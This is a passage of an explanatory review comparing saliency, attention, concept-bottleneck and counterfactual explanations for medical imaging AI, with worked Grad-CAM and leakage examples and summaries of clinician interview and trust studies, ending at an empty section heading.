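# What clinicians want from explanations of medical imaging AI: causal and concept explanations compared with saliency maps

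## Saliency maps, concepts and causes: the explanations being compared

Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging is a set of methods for showing how a model arrived at its answer about a scan. Radiologists already use AI models to read mammograms, detect lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain. Most of these models are neural networks, and a label or probability alone gives a doctor no way to check the reasons for it, so developers add an explanation. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), the most widely used kind in radiology is the saliency map, a coloured overlay (heatmap) showing which parts of an image most influenced the model's output. Other methods name anatomical findings, retrieve similar cases or show what would have changed the answer.

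### One chest X-ray, four explanations

A 63-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough. His chest X-ray shows pneumonia in the upper lobe of the right lung, and an AI assistant gives the same diagnosis. This case, reproduced in Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?*, comes from an experiment with 220 physicians that Prinster and Mahmood (2024) reported in *Care to Explain?* The assistant was simulated, and it explained its advice with either a box around the abnormal area or example images. A real model could explain the same diagnosis in at least four ways.

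| Explanation | What the physician would see | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The X-ray with the right upper lobe coloured red | Where? |
| Concept explanation | Named findings: consolidation present, enlarged heart absent | What? |
| Similar past case | X-rays of earlier patients with pneumonia | Like which case? |
| Counterfactual image | The same X-ray, altered just enough that the model's answer becomes "no pneumonia" | What would change the answer? |

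The physician still has to work out why the area marked in red mattered. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) argue in *GANterfactual* that this is a gap for pneumonia, which appears on an X-ray mainly as opacity, a whitish clouding of the lung. Opacity is a textural feature, which a colour overlay can't show because it marks only location.

A concept explanation names a finding, and the choice of term matters. For the model in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), a radiologist graded how strongly each of 11 findings is linked to each diagnosis. Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) is strongly linked to pneumonia, but "opacities" is linked only weakly, and equally, to pneumonia, suspected cancer and heart failure. A physician who sees "opacities" as the explanation therefore has reason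 to consider other diagnoses. Sruthy and Navamani (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* that even consolidation is not specific to pneumonia, so a model that recognises it correctly has still not ruled out other causes.

Showing similar past cases suits the way radiologists learn, which is by comparing images with ones they have seen before. These cases are only as useful as the collection they come from, and a library of images from young adults offers little guidance on a man of 63. Radiology writers sometimes call such images "global" explanations and highlighted regions "local" ones, as in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. Elsewhere, as in *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, "local" means an explanation of one output and "global" means an explanation of the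 model's overall behaviour.

The counterfactual image differs most from the saliency map. Saliency maps display the scores of an attribution method, which is any method that assigns an importance score to each part of the input. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) explains that attribution methods identify which features support the current prediction, while counterfactuals show what would need to change for the prediction to change. The altered pixels need not resemble a healing lung. A small change with no medical meaning may be enough to change the prediction, and Kelly and colleagues want their method to expose such cases.

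### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM, the saliency method clinicians are most likely to encounter, for convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters over an image in layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because that layer's filters respond to larger structures, such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still preserve their rough position.

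The calculation starts from the network's raw score for one class *c*, here pneumonia. For every activation, Grad-CAM computes a gradient: how much the pneumonia score would rise if that activation rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all *Z* locations of a feature map *k*, which gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

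Here $y^c$ is the score and $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation at row *i* and column *j*. At each location the method multiplies every feature map's activation by that map's weight, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

In a network with only two feature maps, suppose the weights for pneumonia are 0.6 and −0.2. At a location in the right upper lobe where the activations are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 2 + (−0.2) × 1 = 1.0, so the saliency map has the value 1.0 there. At another location, where the activations are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, so the map's value is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want only features that raise the score for the chosen class. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

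Class activation mapping, an older method, worked only for networks of one particular design. Grad-CAM extends it to other convolutional networks without retraining them. In networks of the original design, Grad-CAM's averaged gradients match the weights that the network applies to its feature maps.

That generality has a drawback. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) show that averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM highlight locations the model did not use. Suppose the gradient for the first feature map averages 0.6 over the whole grid but is −0.1 at the location in the upper lobe. Raising the activation there would lower the pneumonia score, yet Grad-CAM still adds 1.2 to the map at that location. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each location.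 They prove that it highlights only locations the model used, provided the network ends in a single fully connected layer.

The map is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the final grid measures 14 × 14. On a 35-centimetre-wide chest X-ray, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide. Software enlarges and smooths the grid before laying it over the image, so the overlay looks more precise than it is.

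### Attention maps and what they leave out

Many newer models are transformers, whose internal "attention weights" look like a ready-made explanation. The chest X-ray model in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) cuts each image into 196 square patches and processes them with 144 "attention heads". For each patch, a head computes a set of weights that add up to one and uses them to combine information from all the patches. An attention map displays these weights, with brighter patches indicating higher weights.

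A high weight need not mean much influence. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector of numbers that the head computes from input *j*. What arrives at the output is the product of the two. A patch with weight 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, and a patch with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.6. The attention map would show the first patch as four times brighter, although it contributes less than a seventh as much. Kobayashi and colleagues found this cancelling in BERT, a language model, where the markers that separate passages received large weights and had small vectors.

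*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that vision transformers reuse uninformative background patches for internal computation, which leaves artefacts in their attention maps. Raw attention is also not specific to a diagnosis, so the same map would accompany "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

Language model researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objected that they had altered the weights separately from the parts of the model that compute them. If an explanation need only be one workable account of the output, it doesn't matter that other weights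 could yield the same prediction. But a physician deciding whether to believe a diagnosis of "pneumonia" needs the highlighted region to be one whose removal would change the diagnosis.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran that test on chest X-rays in *Attention Without Grounding*, using models that take an image and a question and reply in text. They covered each patch of the image in turn with grey, measured how far the model's preference for its answer shifted, and compared the shifts with the attention map. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. On a second dataset, the MedGemma correlations were about 0.06. These results show that attention was no guide to the patches that mattered,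 but the models are small and the correlations too weak to show that attention reliably points to the wrong place.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires an explanation to identify all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Its clinical example is a heatmap that highlights a breast lesion, although altering the lesion barely changes the model's prediction. Such a map is plausible because it agrees with what a radiologist expects, but it is unfaithful.

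A saliency map can also be faithful to the model but make no medical sense. Some models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) have learned to detect the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A map that highlights the drain is useful because clinicians can see that the model is detecting the treatment rather than the disease. A plausible but unfaithful map is more dangerous because nobody can tell it from a good one by looking.

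A saliency map's faithfulness can be tested, but the result depends on how the test removes image regions. Poolpol and colleagues removed regions in order of supposed importance and tracked the model's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. When they blacked the regions out, Grad-CAM scored barely better than a random order (0.347 against 0.355, where lower is better). When they instead blocked the model from using those patches, the gap was much wider (0.336 against 0.512). HiResCAM scored 0.417, worse than Grad-CAM. Its mathematical guarantee covers a type of convolutional network, and this model was a transformer, so the result does not contradict the proof, but it does mean that a proof for one architecture is no reason to trust the maps of another.

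### Three meanings of "causal"

A causal explanation identifies something that, if changed, would change the outcome. In medical imaging, the word "causal" is ambiguous because there is more than one outcome to explain.

The most modest causal claim is that changing part of the image changes the model's output. Anyone who can edit the image and rerun the model can check this. CHAI describes a brain tumour classifier that gave the right answer because of the patient's eyeball, which had nothing to do with causing the tumour.

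A stronger claim is that a finding causes the model's diagnosis. If the pneumonia score falls when the man's right upper lobe is covered, something in that region mattered, but it could be the consolidation or a wire lying across his chest. The claim is easier to test in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its diagnosis from them. An engineer can switch "consolidation" from present to absent without altering the X-ray and see whether the model still predicts pneumonia.

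The most important claim for the patient is about what causes the disease. For example, bacteria infect the lung, fluid fills the air spaces, and the X-ray then shows consolidation. Most concept models compute in the opposite direction, from finding to disease. Rafferty and colleagues built a model that follows the causal direction, from disease to finding. It represents how likely each disease is to produce each finding, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the disease from the findings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.80 at separating diseased from healthy cases, compared with 0.74 for their non-causal concept model and 0.76 for a version that learned its links from data alone. The causal knowledge evidently helped, but a radiologist supplied it, so the model's explanations are not independent evidence of what made a patient ill.

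Confusing these claims can affect treatment. CHAI gives the example of a model that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis and lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. A doctor may conclude that sepsis has caused the low blood pressure and hurry to treat it, but the explanation shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading. An explanation of a model describes the world only as far as the model has learned it. Pneumonia models have learned to recognise portable X-ray equipment and the habits of particular hospitals, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a model would contain no information about the lung.

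### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A physician who has watched an AI assistant miss an obvious pneumonia will probably rate it lower afterwards, and the rating may stay low even if the assistant improves. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of conversational AI in diagnosis, cites earlier research in which trust fell quickly after errors and was hard to restore.

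Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how far the clinician's decision moves towards the AI's answer. A physician who puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, sees the AI's diagnosis and raises her estimate to 70% has relied on it, regardless of how much trust she reports on a questionnaire. Reliance is appropriate when the AI is better than the clinician and inappropriate when it is worse. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulated study of lung nodules on CT, separates trust from reliance, with one hypothesis about radiologists' psychological trust and another about how often they use the AI's recommendations.

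Prinster and Mahmood use the words less carefully. They applied the term "simple trust" to a behaviour, how quickly physicians sided with or against the AI's advice. By that measure, physicians trusted highlighted regions more than example images, whether or not the advice was correct, though the result barely reached statistical significance. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful physicians said the AI was or how confident they felt in their diagnoses.

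Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer uncritically. Suppose the clouding in the man's right upper lobe is a tumour. The model outputs "pneumonia", the heatmap covers the clouding exactly, and a physician who would otherwise have ordered a CT scan prescribes antibiotics. The heatmap makes this mistake more likely because it looks like confirmation of the diagnosis. Paul Yi, a radiologist who worked on the experiment with Prinster and Mahmood, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that relying too heavily on the computer is a problem because AI is not always right.

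A clinician's preference for one kind of explanation is also an attitude, and it may or may not accompany sound use of the AI's advice. Do clinicians prefer causal and concept explanations to saliency maps, and do they make better decisions with the explanations they prefer?

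## What clinicians say they need from an explanation

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed clinicians about what they would use an explanation for, but mostly in the context of alarms, risk scores or medical AI in general rather than imaging. The clearest exception is a study of pathologists. We therefore know more about what an explanation has to achieve than about whether heatmaps or named findings achieve it better.

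### Interviews in Toronto and the Netherlands

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk triage score for a patient who looked well. Neither group discussed imaging.

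The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgment. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a model that sometimes performed poorly if they could see why. They counted a certainty score as a kind of explanation, and suggested that the software alert staff only when it was very certain, because staff already tire of alarms. They liked the idea of seeing similar past patients when making a diagnosis, but not when making decisions under time pressure. Some wanted to see these patients mainly to learn what treatment they had received and how it had turned out.

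These ten people already knew about machine learning tools, and the scenarios had them disagree with the AI from the start, which is when an explanation is most welcome. Even so, people in later interviews wanted many of the same things.

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, surgery and radiology. They discussed AI that uses tabular data such as health records, so this too is not evidence about imaging. The interviewer used a toy example to explain three methods: importance scores for each variable, counterfactuals that changed the patient's data instead of an image, and a model made of short weighted rules.

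Most interviewees preferred the importance scores, which they could take in at a glance, though two said they already knew this method and might be biased towards it. Another drawback was that one interviewee found such a simple account of a complex decision "not believable". Counterfactuals took longer to understand but gave more insight, though they did not show whether the same change would help the patient. Rules resembled the way doctors reason, but two interviewees thought a long set of them would be too complicated to use on the spot.

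The importance scores these clinicians liked belong to health record variables that already have a medical meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Saliency maps also display importance scores, but for patches of an image, so the clinicians' preference doesn't necessarily extend to them. A concept explanation, which lists findings with a weight for each, would be closer to what these clinicians liked.

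In about half the interviews, clinicians asked without prompting what data the model's developers had used, how they had validated the model and how large the sample was. The pathologists in the 2019 study by Cai and colleagues, on AI-assisted diagnosis of prostate cancer, had asked for similar things. According to Röber and colleagues' summary, they wanted to know how conservative or liberal the AI's decisions were and what kind of data it was trained on. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024), a systematic review, describes interviews about prescribing in oncology with 16 physicians and pharmacists, who saw five types of explanation. They generally welcomed the explanations but remained sceptical.

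Developers may not be giving clinicians the information they need. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed interviews about AI decision support in general, held in the Netherlands in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing workflow, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and setting, so a single explanation is unlikely to suit every clinician in a hospital.

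### Validation, explainability and trust

In a Spanish study, *Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 2026), healthcare professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether they trusted AI. The study used six interviews and 41 questionnaires about AI in clinical settings, not imaging in particular. Respondents still wanted explanations to support their own reasoning. They cared more that an explanation rested on medical evidence and agreed with clinical protocols than that it was clear or simple. With 41 responses, the ranking is only a rough guide. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues also warn that recruiting by e-mail may have attracted people already interested in AI, and most respondents were in the region of Navarra.

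These respondents preferred to receive explanations in every clinical context, but a clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, would open an explanation only if the AI's risk estimate differed from their own. This saves time, but it offers no protection when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, such as taking a tumour for pneumonia, because the clinician would never open the explanation.

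*Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026) found almost the opposite ranking. In this experiment, 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rated 16 written scenarios about clinical AI, again not specifically imaging. The scenarios varied eight features, and a statistical model estimated how strongly each affected trust. Explainability had a coefficient (beta) of 0.63, close to those for team consensus (0.64) and a familiar interface (0.71). The coefficient for the AI's stated accuracy was 0.10.

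The two studies conflict partly because they used different methods. In a ranking, people report which reasons matter to them, while a scenario experiment infers what affects their ratings. A doctor can sincerely rank validation first and still respond strongly to an explanation, since people are often poor judges of what influences them. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* (2026), a qualitative study in which professionals described accuracy and reliability as core preconditions of trust, fits this account.

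The two studies also measured different things. An accuracy figure in a scenario is different from clinical validation, which involves testing a model on real patients and usually the approval of people the clinician respects. Some of what respondents meant by validation may therefore have appeared in the experiment as team consensus or supervision. Bias, the other leading concern in the questionnaire, was not among the eight features. The size of a coefficient also depends on how much the scenarios varied each feature. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 95%, for example, would probably sway many more people than a rise from 90% to 92%.

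Seeing an explanation is also different from reading that a system is explainable. Providers saw explanations in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), which did not involve scans. Their average trust rating was 4.95 when the display showed the Centor score, a standard clinical checklist, but 4.62 when it listed how much each feature had contributed and 4.65 when it showed the AI's performance figures. The lower ratings were not necessarily a bad sign, since the study found that explainable AI support improved accuracy.

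Clinicians who rate an AI system as more explainable also don't always rate it as more trustworthy. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026), 68 clinicians were split into three groups, and each group judged a different scenario. The groups' explainability ratings ranged from 3.92 to 4.54, but their trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly, though only a large difference would have been detectable in groups this small.

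The experiment with 275 professionals gives the strongest evidence of these studies that an explanation can raise trust, because it varied the features systematically and had a larger sample. If clinicians respond this way in practice, a hospital could trust a mediocre model with good explanations more than an accurate model without them, so the finding is not a reason to give explanations more weight than accuracy.

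### When explanations conflict

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units how much this would matter to them. The AI used vital signs and other records, not images, to warn up to eight hours ahead that a patient might deteriorate. In one scenario, two methods each listed three main factors behind the same alert. The first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, which the second method did not list.

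The disagreement did not worry participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient either way, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Still, 12 of the 14 said that agreement with their own understanding of the patient built trust. One senior doctor accepted that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion, but said that information out of context could leave a clinician less certain.

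This tolerance may not extend to imaging. Every alert in the scenarios was correct, but a clinician on the ward does not yet know whether an alert is correct, and a strange explanation may be the first sign that it is wrong. Clinicians also respond to an alert in much the same way whatever its cause, whereas treatment depends on the diagnosis. If one heatmap marks the man's right upper lobe and another marks a wire lying across his chest, the physician has reason to doubt that the model detected pneumonia. One of the nurses similarly saw less need for a complex explanation when software assigns beds than when it has to distinguish pneumonia from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

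Participants expected explanations to help junior staff most. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while clinicians are getting to know a tool, and that their experience of how well it performs matters more later.

### Legal worry

One of the Dutch clinicians asked how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a thought that was not their own. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, examined this worry in interviews with ten physicians about a mock system that recommends drug doses. The main questions were about what mistakes the computer might make and what mistakes physicians might make when working with it. These questions did not mention legal risk, so as not to steer the answers.

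The physicians expected errors from inaccurate patient records, from data that leave out what a doctor learns at the bedside, and from recommendations that depart from current guidelines. They also feared that in a busy hospital they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision. Doctors already protect themselves against malpractice claims by documenting their reasoning and ordering extra tests, and these physicians did not know how an AI system would change that.

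Uncertainty about liability can lead physicians to rely on AI too much or too little. Mansi and Riedl reason that a physician who expects blame for overruling the AI may hesitate to do so, while one who expects blame either way may ignore it altogether. They recommend telling physicians how documentation and audit requests might affect a legal case. A radiologist, for example, might need to know whether the hospital stores the heatmap, which could later show that the software had marked a spot the radiologist dismissed. An explanation of the model's reasoning would not provide this information. Earlier research also found that physicians often misjudge their legal risk, so an explanation could ease their worry without reducing their liability.

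### Reliability on similar past cases

Clinicians in several of these studies asked how far they could rely on the AI for the patient in front of them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance to 272 people. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, but not when told its overall accuracy. The information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident and wrong.

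The article is about physicians, but its abstract describes the 272 people only as "participants", so the result should not count as evidence about clinicians. It does show why an average can mislead. Suppose the pneumonia model is right on 92% of all chest X-rays, but on only 30 of the 50 earlier X-rays most like this man's. A physician who saw only the first figure would be more likely to accept the diagnosis, but the second is a good reason to order a CT scan.

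Giving the physician a reliability figure for similar past cases is different from showing those cases as an explanation. The figure shows how often the model was right about them, while the images show what the model treats as alike. Both depend on how developers define similarity. Tonekaboni and colleagues had already pointed out that this is difficult, because patients with the same outcome may have reached it by very different routes.

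Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. Similarly, the clinicians in the Dutch reanalysis experimented with AI systems to find out how the systems behaved. But *Doctors vs. algorithms* (2026) reports two experiments in which an AI misclassified fictitious patients, and the physicians working with it struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted its suggestions. A hospital that records and displays the model's errors would not have to depend on each doctor noticing them.

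### Four needs, and what could meet them

Most of what clinicians ask for falls under four needs. The table lists what each kind of explanation could contribute in imaging, and what would help without explaining the model. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, because these studies did not test the explanations against the needs.

| Need | Saliency map | Concept explanation | Causal explanation | Help that does not explain the model |
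|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the answer | Shows where to look again | Names findings to confirm on the scan | Shows what would change the model's output | A second reader or another test |
| Know when the AI fails | Helps if the highlighted area is plainly irrelevant | Helps if a named finding is plainly wrong | Can expose reliance on an irrelevant feature | Certainty scores, training data, reliability on similar cases |
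| Decide what to do next | Offers little beyond a location | Can suggest other diagnoses to rule out | Helps if it concerns the disease, not just the output | Guidelines, recommended actions, outcomes of similar patients |
| Justify the decision | Gives a location but no medical reason | Gives reasons in terms colleagues use | Can support a claim about the model or the disease, but not both at once | Validation studies, protocols, records of the decision |

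Concept explanations seem best suited to checking an AI's answer. A physician who is told that the answer is based on "consolidation" can look for it on the X-ray and disagree if they don't see it. This may not help clinicians catch more errors, though. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but don't necessarily improve their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

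Of the needs clinicians describe, knowing when the AI fails depends least on an explanation of the individual output. A heatmap over a chest drain can reveal a failure, but a heatmap over the correct lobe cannot show that the model often confuses tumours with pneumonia there. Clinicians need a record of the model's past errors to see that pattern.

Clinicians have long asked for explanations they can act on. Focus group participants in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020), which dealt with predictions of patient risk rather than scans, wanted displays to emphasise actionable information. Physicians also appear to value causal and mechanistic explanations, as do people standing in for patients, according to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a clinical scenario study. But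 an explanation of what caused a model's answer may not help clinicians choose a treatment, which has to act on the disease. For example, an X-ray altered so that the model answers "no pneumonia" doesn't show which antibiotic to prescribe.

To justify a decision, clinicians need reasons that other people can examine. A physician who confirms consolidation in the right upper lobe on the X-ray can cite it in the notes as a reason, whether or not the model used that finding. But if she writes that the AI based its diagnosis on the consolidation, she is making a claim about the model and needs a faithful explanation to support it.

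## Anatomical concepts as explanations in fetal ultrasound

In a third-trimester growth scan, clinicians estimate the fetus's weight by measuring its head, abdomen and thigh bone (femur) on ultrasound images. Poor images make the estimate less accurate, so each image should show a "standard plane", a cross-section that meets the criteria of the International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG). A standard head plane, for example, must show two brain structures, the thalamus and the cavum septi pellucidi, but not the cerebellum. The head must also look symmetrical and fill more than half of the image.

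If an AI model rejects an image, its explanation can use anatomical terms, such as "cavum septi pellucidi not visible". The argument for such explanations is that clinicians justify a reading by naming findings, and they can check a named finding against the image and correct it if it is wrong. A saliency map shows where something influenced the model but not what it was, so concept explanations should be easier to verify.

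### Naming findings and recognising patterns

The ISUOG criteria for standard planes are a list of findings, so clinicians almost by definition justify a reading of these planes by naming findings. *A Cognitive Explainer for Fetal ultrasound images classifier Based on Medical Concepts* (2022) also describes sonographers as often searching for supporting evidence before they identify a plane.

Experts can recognise patterns without listing features, and may name their reasons only afterwards. In *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024) let clinicians use a concept model while scanning patients. An experienced sonographer found its predictions generally accurate but tended to rely on their own judgement.

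Clinicians can also work with anatomy displayed as a pattern. Sakai, Komatsu and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening*, built a model that detects 18 structures, mostly in and around the heart, and plots the detections in a video as a single curve. A normal heart gives a typical shape, and a heart defect distorts it. With the curve, 27 examiners became better at telling normal from abnormal hearts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, residents improved from 0.616 to 0.748, fellows from 0.829 to 0.890 and experts from 0.966 to 0.975. The curve may not account for all of the improvement, because the examiners also received an abnormality score and were watching the same 40 videos for the second time.

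Concepts may not match how experts recognise an image, but they are still useful for justifying a decision, which is mainly why the clinicians interviewed in Toronto wanted explanations. For example, a sonographer who rejects an image at a glance still has to tell a trainee what is wrong with it.

### Where and what

Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022) write in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded* that visual explanations leave the user to work out "what is this". They illustrate the difficulty of the task with two similar femur images, one of which fails the criteria because the right end of the bone is unclear. A heatmap that coloured the femur would look much the same on both. A missing landmark is even harder to show with a heatmap, because there is nothing in the image to colour.

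Naming a structure is an incomplete explanation unless the model also shows where it is. A clinician who reads "thalamus visible" can't tell which grey patch the model took for the thalamus, and Lin and colleagues note that users asked for spatial feedback. Their model therefore provides labelled outlines of the anatomy as well as named findings. The outlines differ from saliency maps because they mark where the model located a structure, not how much that region influenced the answer.

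### From image to concepts to answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write a concept bottleneck model as two functions in sequence. The first, *g*, takes the image *x* and computes a score for each concept. The second, *f*, takes only those scores and computes the answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

*f* receives only the scores, not the image itself, so a clinician can correct a score and run *f* again. Other methods, such as TCAV and concept relevance propagation, look for concepts inside a model trained without them, so there is generally no single value to correct.

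Here is an invented example. A model checks a head image for four concepts and wrongly marks the cavum septi pellucidi as absent.

| Concept | Weight in *f* | Model's score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamus visible | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cavum septi pellucidi visible | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Head symmetrical | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Head fills more than half the image | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose *f* multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 8. The total is 3 + 0 + 2 + 2 − 8 = −1, which the logistic function converts to a 27% probability that this is a standard plane, so the model classifies it as non-standard. The clinician can see the cavum on the scan and changes its score to 1. The total rises to 2 and the probability to 88%, which changes the classification to standard. With a heatmap, she could have disagreed with the classification but would have had no score to correct.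 But if she had mistaken some other structure for the cavum, her correction would have made a correct classification wrong.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays to test how correcting a model's predicted concepts affects its error. Their models predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then graded the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. Before correction, the concept models' typical error (root mean square) was between 0.418 and 0.435 grade points, slightly below the 0.441 of a model without concepts. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

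The researchers simulated these corrections, without involving a radiologist, by replacing the model's scores with values already in the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist. The experiment shows that the right corrections improve the answer, but it didn't test whether clinicians would notice which concepts were wrong. Koh and colleagues call their results from a parallel test on bird photographs optimistic because they assumed that experts identify every concept correctly.

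Correcting a model's concept scores can fail to improve its predictions, even when the corrections are right. Koh and colleagues trained one knee model to prioritize the final grade much more than the concepts, and it became slightly less accurate when they replaced its concept scores with the true values. The scores did not correspond closely enough to the concepts they were named after.

Koh and colleagues also stress that a correction changes a value inside the model, not the patient's knee.

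### Hidden information in concept scores

A concept's score can carry information about something other than that concept, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the model gives the cavum a score of 0.62 in images where the head is symmetrical and 0.58 where it is not. A clinician would read both as "probably visible", but *f* could learn to use the difference. The explanation would then name the cavum even though the prediction depended partly on symmetry. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to using graded scores instead of a plain yes or no.

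Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". This extra information helps the model classify people correctly, so an accuracy test would not reveal the leakage.

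Researchers can measure leakage if they have the true concept labels. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses this score for each concept *i*:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_i^*, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty a concept removes. The first fraction uses the model's score $\hat{c}_i$ and the second uses the true label $c_i^*$. If the true label for whether the cavum is visible removes 40% of the uncertainty, but the model's score removes 55%, the leakage is 0.15. The extra information must have come from something other than the cavum's visibility.

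A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts don't explain its answer at all. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 and another design scored only 0.0017. The second design scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

Developers can reduce leakage by changing how they train the model. Joint training fits *f* and *g* together, so *g*'s scores can adjust to suit *f*. Sequential training fits *g* first, then trains *f* on *g*'s scores. Independent training trains *f* only on the true labels, so *f* can't learn a code hidden in *g*'s scores. Koh and colleagues found that the independent knee model had a slightly higher error than the other two before correction, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected. It is therefore the better choice only if clinicians will correct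 the concepts.

Another remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before it reaches *f*, as in the "hard" models discussed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Lin and colleagues consider yes-or-no concepts too unreliable for ultrasound, where image quality varies a lot.

Neither remedy ensures that *g* uses the right part of the image. Lin and colleagues cite *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) for evidence that even independently trained models fail to use the right part. That evidence came from saliency maps, so saliency maps can be a useful check on a concept model.

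### Segmented anatomy and quality criteria

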